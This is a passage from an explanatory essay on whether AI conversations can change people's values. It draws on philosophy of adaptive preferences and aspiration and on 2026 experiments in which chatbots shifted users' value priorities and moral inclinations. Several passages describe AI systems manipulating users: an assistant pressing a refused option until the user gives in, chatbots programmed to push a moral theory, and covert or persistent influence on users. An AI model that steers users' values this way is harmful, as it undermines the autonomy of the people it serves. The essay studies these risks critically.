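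The model gives less support than it might seem to the claim that information changes values. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, the approach behind Mira's weighted sums, with some added flexibility. The model's weighing relation never changes. Dietrich and List themselves say that one can reinterpret this relation as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and that the choice between the two readings depends partly on the observer. A defender of fixed values could accept the whole model and say that Mira's values are her weighing relation. On that reading, the AI system changed which properties motivated her, and so her preference, but not her values.

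### Preferences assembled during comparison

Both accounts so far assume that Mira had something definite before the conversation, either old weights or a weighing relation. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein helped to develop a more radical idea, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Their best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Offered two gambles, many people choose the one with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, so which gamble they rank higher depends on whether the experimenter asks them to choose or to set a price.

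A car example from Dietrich and List shows how this could happen. A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and green, and a Hybrid is big and green. Suppose that a buyer ranks speed above size, size above greenness and greenness above speed. When she compares two cars, she attends only to the properties on which they differ:

- The Beetle and the Hybrid are both green, so she compares speed with size and prefers the Beetle.
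- The Hybrid and the Hummer are both big, so she compares greenness with speed and prefers the Hybrid.
- The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, so she compares size with greenness and prefers the Hummer.

Suppose a buyer prefers car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. If an AI system showed her two of the cars, let her pick one, and then asked her to choose between that car and the third, it could lead her to any of the three by choosing the order. It would tell her nothing false, and she would have no earlier ranking for it to distort.

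Few psychologists think people build every preference from scratch. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences in unfamiliar areas and develop stable ones with experience. A father-to-be who notices that some pushchairs are heavier than others may not know whether weight is good, because it makes a pushchair steadier, or bad, because it makes one harder to manoeuvre. An experienced parent knows that she wants a light pushchair and that lightness matters most to her.

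Hoeffler and Ariely tested which kinds of experience settle a preference. They used unpleasant noises so that none of their 84 student participants would have relevant experience. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, and the researchers told participants that most of their pay would depend on points. Some participants only read descriptions of the noises, while others also heard them. Another group made easy choices between noises that differed only in points. The rest faced trade-offs, such as six seconds at loudness 6 for 0.15 points against six seconds at loudness 7 for 0.40 points. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs and rated how sure they were of each choice.

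Preferences stabilised fastest among participants who had faced trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and choosing repeatedly also increased stability. This suggests that an AI system may do more to settle users' preferences by asking them to choose between realistic options than by only listing facts.

The finding doesn't show whether the participants created their preferences or discovered them. Someone who has always hated loud noises more than long ones might need a few hard choices to find that out. Preferences about noises in a laboratory are also very different from values. People choosing a career or a religion usually have some relevant experience, so constructing preferences probably matters most for narrow, unfamiliar choices.

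### What happened when people saw other ways of living

Field experiments can test whether exposure to alternatives changes what people want. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Doba, a poor, mountainous district of Ethiopia. The researchers wanted to know whether people invest little partly because they struggle to imagine a better future. When the study began in 2010, very few households had a mobile phone and none had a television.

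The researchers sampled 1,152 households in 64 villages. They randomly invited some household heads and their spouses to watch four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar areas who had prospered in farming or business through their own efforts. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a control group only answered surveys. The researchers returned after six months and again after five years, when they traced 96 per cent of households.

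To measure aspirations, interviewers asked people what level of income and assets they would like to achieve, and what level of education they would like their oldest child to achieve. They asked separately what people expected to reach within ten years.

| What the researchers measured | Result for the documentary group after five years |
|---|---|
| Wants | Higher aspirations |
| Beliefs | Higher expectations, but no change in beliefs about the returns to technology |
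| Attitudes and character | No change in patience, willingness to take risks or grit |
| Behaviour | About 36 per cent more spending on children's education and around one extra hour of work a day on the family farm |
| Living standards | 29 per cent more durable goods and one and a half fewer weeks of food insecurity a year, but no change in consumption spending |

The placebo group did no better than the control group, so the outing itself can't explain the results. The experiment is an unusually strong test of whether people will act differently after learning how others live.

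The higher aspirations are weaker evidence that respondents' values changed. Bernard and colleagues say that their measure of aspirations captures roughly the most that respondents believe is possible. A farmer who had always wanted a better house could name a higher figure because she now thought she might get one. That would still be an important change, and it is the one Sen's account of deprivation would lead us to expect. But it can be explained without supposing that she began to value prosperity or schooling only after seeing the films.

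Besides giving information, the documentaries showed the emotions that came with setbacks and success, through characters Bernard and colleagues chose so that viewers would identify with them. The researchers warn that results may differ elsewhere, because people in the study area had so little exposure to media that a single screening was memorable. A chatbot's suggestion is unlikely to be as memorable to someone who uses it every day.

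Bernard and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of television, both by economists who compared places that received it at different times. Jensen and Oster (2009) followed Indian villages as some gained cable. In those that did, women became less likely to say that domestic violence was acceptable, expressed a weaker preference for sons and had fewer children. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data and questioned, among other things, how Jensen and Oster measured women's autonomy, but Jensen and Oster defended their findings. In Brazil, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) found that women had fewer children in areas that received the Globo network, whose soap operas mostly portrayed small families.

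The Indian study comes closer to measuring values because its researchers asked women about their attitudes, but the women may also have learned which answers sounded respectable. The Brazilian researchers measured births, so they can't distinguish women who came to want fewer children from women who had always wanted fewer and now saw that a small family was acceptable. Neither study assigned television at random, so both depend on the assumption that places with and without it would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

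### Whether adaptation is a fault

Many sensible people adjust their wants to their circumstances, though Elster's fox looks foolish for doing so. A student who can't sing, for example, may give up on opera and come to love accountancy. Some philosophers argue that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell good ones from bad by asking how the person herself appraises them. On this view, if the accountant reflects on how she came to like her work and is glad that she did, her preference is worth pursuing.

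This test respects the person's own judgement, but it is hard to specify. People can endorse confused preferences after a little reflection, and requiring full information about every alternative would bring back the problems Sobel and Rosati raised for full-information accounts. A woman who has adapted to deprivation may also endorse her modest wants for the same reason she has them.

Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptive preferences are a red herring. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* summarises his case: when such a preference is bad, something other than adaptation makes it bad. Philosophers who criticise adaptive preferences do tend to appeal to something else, such as objective values (Nussbaum) or autonomy (Elster and Ben Colburn). If Dorsey is right, designers who worry about an AI system that entrenches low expectations should ask directly whether the user is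 badly off or has lost control of her choices, and treat the history of her preference as at most a clue.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these preferences involve a distinctive error of reasoning. Suppose a buyer cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because she has a long commute. The efficient car sells out. Her commute is still long, so she has no reason to care less about fuel efficiency. If she starts to care less anyway, she has let the car's availability change a judgement that was based on her commute. She may still reasonably buy the other car, since she should consider what is available when deciding what to buy.

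By this standard, Mira made a mistake if she wanted free time to look after her father and came to care less about having free time only because every job seemed to have long hours. If her father had recovered, the same change would have been reasonable. A value learner that observes only her job choices can't distinguish these two cases, but an AI system that talks to her could ask why she changed.

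Dorsey's argument does not count against the claim that learning of alternatives changes what people want. Even if adaptation is never a fault in itself, hearing that something is available may still revive a want for it.

### Learning of an alternative and not wanting it

Learning of an alternative often does not change what people want. *Parental aspirations for children's education* (2020), the International Food Policy Research Institute's account of a seminar on the Ethiopian experiment, reports that educational aspirations for children were lower among mothers and among parents who had never been to school, especially for daughters and for schooling beyond secondary level. The documentaries did not change these aspirations. They raised spending on education but did not change the gap between girls and boys.

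Each mechanism offers an explanation. These parents may have seen the films and still thought higher education wasn't possible for a daughter. They may have understood the option but not been motivated by its advantages. Or they may have understood it perfectly well and not wanted it, because they judged that something else mattered more.

Supporters of the view need to allow that some refusals are not due to adaptation. If they attribute every refusal to it, no evidence could count against them, just as none can count against an economist who explains every new taste as new knowledge. An AI system built on the same assumption would be worse, because it could treat a user's "no" as a symptom of adaptation and keep raising the option until she gave in.

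The defensible claim is that learning of an alternative sometimes changes what a person wants, which leaves open what determines whether it does. What the person does afterwards may play a part. In the Ethiopian study, the films' effects on aspirations were positive but less certain just after the screening and at six months, and clear after five years. Bernard and colleagues suggest that viewers may have started to invest, seen the returns and then aimed higher.

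## The view that a change of values needs the person's own initiative

If Bernard and colleagues are right, the changes that the films seemed to cause in the Ethiopian viewers came partly from the viewers' own efforts. Some philosophers think people generally acquire new values this way. On their view, other people can show a person something worth caring about, but she has to make the effort to care about it herself.

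This view combines three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose the AI system praises independence, and Mira doesn't think it over, try it out or ask to hear more.

| Claim | What follows if Mira takes no initiative | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Her values stay as they were | A lasting change of values that the person neither started nor directed |
| Constitutive | Her values may change, but the new value isn't really her own | A value that someone never sought but clearly holds as her own |
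| Normative | Her values may change, but not legitimately | An unsought change that nobody could reasonably object to |

Researchers can test the causal claim by experiment. The constitutive claim depends on what makes a value someone's own, and the normative claim depends on how people and the systems they build ought to treat each other. But if the causal claim held without exception, no value would ever change without the person's initiative, so there would be no such changes to call inauthentic or illegitimate. Anyone who fears that an AI system could change people's values without their initiative must therefore think that the causal claim is sometimes false.

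### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

The philosopher Agnes Callard develops a detailed account of initiative in her book *Aspiration* (2018). In *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), an interview excerpt on the blog Leiter Reports, she asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about. Her example is someone who takes a music appreciation class. The obvious reason to take it is that classical music is valuable, but the student presumably doesn't see its value yet.

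Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, and says that the aspirant acts on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value she only partly grasps. Part of such a reason appeals to her as she is now, and she will fully understand the rest only once she has changed. Suppose the AI system's remark leaves Mira with a vague sense that independence has some value. She asks her present manager to let her run a small project alone. She already understands one part of her reason, that the project will look good on her CV. The other part is the value that deciding for herself may turn out to have, which she can't yet judge. She makes mistakes, minds some of them less than she expected, and asks for another project. In time she may value independence for its own sake and stop thinking about her CV.

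Mira is doing more than finding a better way to get what she already wants. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard considers the "internalist" view that people can work out what they have reason to do by reasoning correctly from their current desires. She argues that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying the values one already has, so proleptic reasons don't fit this view. If she is right, an AI system that extrapolated Mira's informed preferences from her current desires could miss the values she was working towards.

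Callard mostly defends the causal claim that parents, teachers and lovers can transform someone, but typically only if that person takes part. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, quotes her remark that some of this is "not work someone can do for or to you". The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and Callard distinguishes aspiration from changes of value that other people bring about in someone. She also calls the aspirant's work "self-creation", which comes closer to the constitutive claim that the new value is the aspirant's own because she made herself into someone who holds it.

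Thomason (2019), in a review of *Aspiration*, describes Callard's subject as the moral agency of acquiring new values. An account of that agency can't show how often people acquire values without it. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard is describing something real but objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits, with no actual desire for them. The objection matters because many music students enjoy some of what they hear from the start. If that enjoyment keeps them going, a defender of fixed values can say, much as Stigler and Becker did, that they always wanted musical pleasure and are getting better at finding it. Callard's account better explains people who enjoy very little at first and persist anyway.

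### Hidden adaptation and deliberate planning

An aspirant knows that she is trying to change, whereas Elster's fox doesn't notice that he has stopped wanting the grapes. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) builds on this difference by contrasting adaptation like the fox's with character planning, in which someone recognises what is out of reach and deliberately changes her wants to suit. For example, a person who is always hungry might cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Both processes fit wants to the available options, so Colburn needs to explain why only the fox's threatens autonomy.

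He rejects the simple answer that the fox's change was unconscious. People rarely cultivate their desire for sleep at the end of the day, but nobody thinks the desire is any less their own. He thinks the important question is whether the explanation for a preference *has* to stay hidden from the person. He calls an influence covert if it would no longer explain her preference once she knew about it.

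Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They assume they want it because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may find their own reasons to want it, or may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because he can't reach them.

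Mira's case seems different because she can know that the AI system's remark about independence set her thinking and still value independence. Colburn's test would give a different result if the system had praised her warmly every time she mentioned independence and her enthusiasm depended on her not noticing the praise.

Colburn holds a version of the constitutive claim, since he thinks covert influence stops people from deciding for themselves what is valuable. But he doesn't require initiative. On his account, a person endorses a value if she *would* judge it worthwhile on reflection, even if she never reflects. He describes a talented geneticist and pianist who sets out to cure cancer without ever weighing the two careers. She has still decided for herself, because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice. A value someone never sought can therefore be fully her own.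 Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence of mind but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so passing his test doesn't prove that Mira's new value is hers.

### Self-determination as the mark of legitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable, that only some changes in values are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that developers must make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

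Ammann judges the process by which values change and not the result, because someone whose values have changed will also judge the result by different standards. Three examples illustrate the approach:

- Daniel dozes through a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love jazz.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it.
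- Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation system serves up one jazz video after another. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed.

All three now love jazz, but Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Daniel entered the process freely and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Ammann calls this self-determination and treats it as a matter of degree. Finley falls somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the platform's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and compulsive viewing can make it harder to stop.

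This is the normative claim, and it requires the causal claim to be false in some cases, since the cult does change what Elsa values. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and doesn't claim that it settles every case.

Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change makes it harder to argue that an AI system should simply leave people's values alone. Suppose George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant matches hobbies to the values he already has, he is less likely to discover a way of living he would have learned to value. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". When people express what they care about as an explicit measure, such as a student's grade average, they tend to pay less attention to what it omits, such as curiosity. They then have fewer chances to notice that the measure needs correcting.

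### An adviser that reasons with the user

Lang imagines an AI adviser that tries to help each user live better by her own standards. It keeps one model of her as she is now and another of her "aspirational self", the person she wants to become. It gives advice meant to narrow the gap between the two.

For example, a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser has learned that she wants to be a vegetarian and reminds her of this. She replies that this isn't who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood her from the start, her values have really changed, or she still holds the value and is making excuses. The adviser will indulge her excuses if it always accepts what she says, but it will resist genuine changes if it always holds her to her original values. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

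Lang uses Callard's account of weakness of will to explain why the traveller's conflict is so difficult. Callard thinks some conflicts divide a person between two ways of evaluating the same choice, each of which excludes the other's reasons. The taste of the meat counts for the traveller when she thinks as a hungry guest, but not at all when she thinks as a vegetarian. She can't settle the matter by weighing her reasons, because the two outlooks differ on which reasons count. Lang thinks the adviser should side by default with the outlook she endorses on reflection, but not in every case, because the weaker outlook may be the beginning of a better value. In Mark Twain's novel, for example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so.

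Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. If a user says she has given up utilitarianism because it is too demanding, the adviser might ask how she felt when the adviser suggested giving more to charity, whether her ideals had seemed too demanding before, and whether she had lived up to them then. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change would need more support from her than a small one with a clear motive. She would have to justify only her belief that her values had changed, not the new values themselves. If her answers didn't settle whether they had changed, the adviser would leave its models unchanged until it learned more.

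This design gives the user's own reasoning a real role, but people who explain themselves fluently will get the adviser to update sooner than people who can't, even if both have changed equally. Lang says designers need to do further work for users with little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussion. His paper is a philosophical proposal, so it offers no evidence about how users would respond to being questioned this way.

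Lang accepts Callard's point that nobody can do the aspirant's work for her. But he worries that a user who thinks the machine knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about what she values and then come to value it. If that can happen, an AI system can change someone's values with very little initiative on her part. The case for reasoning together is therefore safer if it rests on the constitutive claim that values formed without the user's participation would not be her own, and the normative claim that the adviser would have no right to instil them.

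### A 28-day trial of talking to a chatbot

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the causal claim, although it measured a preference and not a value. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or open-ended conversations about anything. They also randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, which made nine groups in all.

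Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both a chatbot and a human.

| Conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after | Odds ratio for choosing AI afterwards, with 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% | Comparison group |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% | 2.25 (1.55 to 3.25) |
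| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% | 3.03 (2.09 to 4.38) |

The odds of choosing AI are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't. After the trial, they were 43.2/56.8, or about 0.76, in the personal group and 19.0/81.0, or about 0.23, in the non-personal group, a ratio of about 3.2. Shi and colleagues' ratio of 3.03 adjusts for participants' initial choices and whether they used text or voice.

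Participants had volunteered and contributed to the conversations, but the researchers decided that they should talk every day and, in the personal group, what they should talk about. The design didn't require anyone to want to become someone who confides in chatbots. Participants' preferences changed anyway, and those who chose their own topics didn't change more than those who received personal prompts. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of choice, because the conversations also differed in content. Emotional support accounted for 43.1 per cent of them in the personal group and 9.6 per cent in the open-ended group. The trial also didn't include people who had started daily conversations on their own initiative.

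Shi and colleagues did vary whether participants got the partner they preferred in two shorter experiments. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After a five-minute chat, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Talking to an AI made even people who had preferred a human more likely to choose an AI next time.

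Choosing an AI did affect how people felt about the conversation. On most measures, they rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI, although an automated assessment found its replies equally empathetic either way. People found the conversation less rewarding when they hadn't chosen an AI, but it still changed what they wanted next.

These experiments had people confide in a chatbot rather than telling them that chatbots make good confidants. Information alone might have had much less effect, particularly if confiding in a chatbot is what L. A. Paul calls an epistemically transformative experience, one that teaches a person something they couldn't learn without having it.

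The shift may not have involved values. In the short experiments, people thought better of the AI's emotional support after talking to it, including those who had asked for a human. They may have wanted to feel understood all along and revised their opinion of who could help. The 28-day trial also relied on what people said they would choose and didn't track whom they turned to. Its analysis covers the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who met its requirements, such as keeping up with the daily tasks. The results are evidence against the causal claim if it covers everyday preferences, but not if it is only about values.

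A defender could add that participation mattered even here, since people who shared more problems and disclosed more feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards. But the link was slightly stronger for people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often. These are all correlations, and people who were already starting to like the chatbot may have confided in it more.

### Whether initiative can carry the weight

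The AI system gave Mira the idea of asking her manager for a project of her own, though she seems to be taking the initiative when she asks. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which builds on Callard's work, accepts that teachers, families, markets and stories always shape what people aspire to. But it warns that AI can combine these scattered influences into a single fast route, so that a person seems to have chosen a future before understanding what they would give up and what else they could do. Suppose the system describes Mira as "someone who values independence" and drafts a plan for getting job B by Friday. She carries out every step herself, but has little time to compare options, be disappointed or change her mind.

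A defender of this view cannot reasonably require initiative that nobody else has influenced, because nobody has such initiative. The defender can instead use Colburn's test and ask whether Mira would keep her new aim after learning how she came by it, or follow Ammann and ask whether she can still slow down or stop. Both tests are useful, but an induced aim could pass them. Mira may know exactly where the plan came from, be free to drop it, and carry on mainly because it was there. Lang suggests that advisers should by default influence people with restraint, and notes that advertisers, campaigns and friends already nudge people all the time. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because few advertisers talk to someone every day and have a model of the person she hopes to become.

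Even a change that someone clearly chose can look illegitimate. Colburn mentions a person who fails to reform his own character and openly hires an expert to do it with covert techniques, which work only if he doesn't notice them. Colburn also cites David Zimmerman's concern about self-abnegation, where someone with drastically limited options deliberately gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Something seems to have gone wrong even though she knows what she is doing. Ammann allows that Elsa may have gone to the cult's first meetings freely, but that isn't enough, because self-determination has to last throughout the process. The woman who gives up her desires is harder to account for, because she may stay in control from beginning to end. The trouble lies in the options she was given, which a test of initiative doesn't cover.

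Other changes seem acceptable although nobody asked for them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that public health bodies try to change people's preferences about smoking, and regard this as justified because addiction and misinformation helped form those preferences. Supporters of the normative claim can reply that a campaign against smoking works in the open and leaves smokers free to ignore it. They can also say that correcting misinformation restores a person's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, similarly doesn't count it as distortion when a user adjusts her values after the AI corrects a factual mistake. Supporters who give either reply no longer require that the person start the change, only that she be able to understand and refuse it.

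Upbringing is the most common exception to the causal claim. Children come to value honesty, or their parents' religion, long before they could set out to do so. They take part in a sense, by imitating, questioning and rebelling, but few start or direct the process. The causal claim is therefore false as a general law. It remains plausible for adults acquiring values that take time and practice to appreciate, the cases Callard cares most about.

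Upbringing is also a problem for the constitutive claim. A woman who says her parents taught her to be honest, and that she is glad they did, knows why she values honesty and endorses it. It would be odd to tell her that the value isn't hers. Colburn also discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. According to Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy, her wish to be obedient should prevail, because it is a judgement about her other desires. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she left the dishes in the sink, and Colburn agrees that her upbringing makes the wish to obey suspect.

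Neither the honest daughter nor the obedient wife took the initiative, so initiative can't be the difference between them. Colburn suggests that the wife may have come to want to obey because her society offered so little to an independent-minded woman. His test would then be whether she could know that this was the reason and still want to obey.

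## Experiments on whether conversations with AI shift values

Three research teams published experiments in 2026 that bear on whether values change only through a person's own sustained effort. If they do, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot should not change them. The teams set out to measure values or moral judgements, whereas the 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues recorded a preference about whom to confide in. One team used chatbots that helped people reason without recommending anything, and the other two used chatbots that argued for a side.

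### Chatbots that recommend nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied the kind of help that Mira asked for. They gave 200 US adults three dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts, in which personal interests conflict with commitments to other people. In the first, a man has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where he and his partner prefer to live. In the second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

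Participants took the dilemmas one at a time, writing at least 30 words of advice on each and then answering a values questionnaire. An AI system helped them only with the second dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main considerations. Participants then wrote freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers prompted each chatbot to act as a thinking partner and not to advocate any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The prompt did not name any values.

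The remaining 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the output of the same three models. The control group was therefore informed too, so the study compares reading with chatting, where people could ask their own questions.

The questionnaire was a version of Schwartz's, which describes people with various goals and asks participants how much each is like them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers divided its 57 items into three sets of 19, so that nobody answered the same item twice. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

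personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A score of zero means that a person gives equal weight to personal and social values. If someone's self-enhancement rating rises by one point and nothing else changes, her score rises by 3/7, or about 0.43.

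All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, the chat groups had moved further towards personal focus than the control group had, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, gives effect sizes (*d*) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which are small to medium by the usual conventions.

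The difference disappeared by the next task. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system, the chat groups' shifts differed from the control group's by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The chat groups had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group had risen by 0.11, which accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. All four groups finished with a somewhat more personal focus than they started with, so giving advice or answering the questionnaire repeatedly may have had a small effect of its own.

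Most of the shift came from higher self-enhancement scores. Participants rated most values as slightly more like them, with self-enhancement rising the most, and didn't report caring much less about other people. By the third task, people in the chat groups varied less than the control group in how strongly they ranked some values above others. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the chat groups had come to agree on which values should rank highest.

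Participants' written advice also shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But participants who borrowed more from their chats did not shift more. The researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so the study can't show whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

### Whether the conversation caused the shift

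The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a live chatbot could add others. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from new information. For example, a participant advising the sports scholar could ask what a law degree might lead to and learn something that the control group never read.

The chat groups also spent longer on the second dilemma, by a median of 3.7 minutes, and longer thought can change evaluations without any new information. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked 178 people to rate snack foods, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again. Some participants also rated both snacks while choosing. These ratings were further apart than the first ones, and the final ratings moved part of the way back. Liking a snack is very different from holding a value,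 but the chat groups showed a similar pattern of change and partial reversal.

Extra thought doesn't easily explain why all three chat groups moved towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots share an outlook common in Western, educated and wealthy societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. Their experiment didn't test this, and the control text came from the same three models. The shift may also have come from the dilemmas, in which the person asking for advice always had a personal ambition or plan that others stood in the way of. A chatbot that focused on what the asker wanted could have pushed readers towards personal goals without having any general outlook.

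### Momentary priorities and lasting values

The questionnaire asks people what they are like in general, which is why psychologists use it to measure lasting values. Yet the answers moved within minutes and then moved back. A single set of answers therefore mixes at least two things, the person's lasting values and whatever happens to be on her mind:

score = lasting value + momentary influence + measurement error

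If Mira filled in the questionnaire just after the AI system had mentioned independence, she might score high on it because she had always valued it, because she had just started to value it, or because she had spent ten minutes thinking about it. Researchers would need to measure her values again later to tell whether the score only reflected those ten minutes, and they would need a measurement from before the conversation to tell whether she had always valued independence or had just started to.

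Rahman and colleagues interpret their result as a change in momentary value priorities, and note that a person's broader ranking of values usually changes over years. This interpretation fits both the view that information does not change values and Dietrich and List's model, in which a consideration may motivate someone only while she attends to it.

A brief shift can have lasting consequences because people often consult chatbots when they are making a decision. If Mira's interest in independence lasts only an afternoon, but she signs a contract that afternoon, she still ends up in a different job.

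Reported priorities don't always return to normal so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's priorities, for example by asking them to write down reasons for a named value. The exercises had small to medium effects, and one that took 30 minutes produced a change that was still detectable four weeks later. Unlike the thinking-partner chats, the exercises steered people towards particular values, as did the chatbots in the next two studies.

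### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the theory that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

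The researchers measured how far each person leaned towards each theory, using a method by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good overall, so the theories disagree about whether to do it. In the other ten, the harm would do too little good to justify it, so both theories reject it. The method works as follows:

- *U*, the utilitarian inclination, is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, minus the share she rejects when they disagree.
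- *D*, the deontological inclination, is the share she rejects when they disagree, divided by 1 − *U*.

Suppose someone rejects nine of ten acts that are wrong under both theories, and six of ten that are wrong under only one. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the second ten, her *U* doubles to 0.6 and her *D* falls to 0.75. Because the two scores can change separately, the method can show whether a chatbot strengthened one inclination or weakened the other.

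| Inclination | Difference between the two chatbot groups just after the chats | Difference two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | *d* = 0.98 | *d* = 0.73 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, the deontological chatbot's group kept about 72 per cent of its average gain, and the utilitarian chatbot's group kept about 81 per cent. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the *d* values measure the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots, which is likely to be larger than the effect of either chatbot compared with no conversation. But answering the dilemmas three times can't explain the result, because repetition should have affected both groups in the same way.

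In the second study, Lyu and colleagues added a group that judged the dilemmas alone, and assigned 274 Americans to that group or to one of the chatbots. Compared with people in that group, those who talked to the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (*d* = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) but had no clear effect on the deontological one.

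Participants then said whether they agreed with 11 proposed policies and would vote for them, ranging from free choice on abortion to compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Neither chatbot's task was to discuss politics. The researchers estimated an indirect effect for each policy by multiplying how much the chatbot changed a person's moral inclination by how strongly that inclination was associated with their view of the policy. The deontological chatbot's estimated indirect effect was to lower agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect was on abortion, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear indirect effect on any policy.

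These results are the best evidence in the three experiments that a change can spread beyond the subject of the conversation, as a change of values should, but they are still fairly weak. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots but couldn't randomly assign participants' moral inclinations, so some other difference between more and less deontological people could explain their views on policy. Every proposal was also for a new policy. The researchers expected deontological participants to avoid actively approving something that might be wrong, but people who had simply become more cautious would have given the same answers. A proposal to repeal one of the policies would have helped distinguish these explanations.

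### Five-minute chats with a hidden aim

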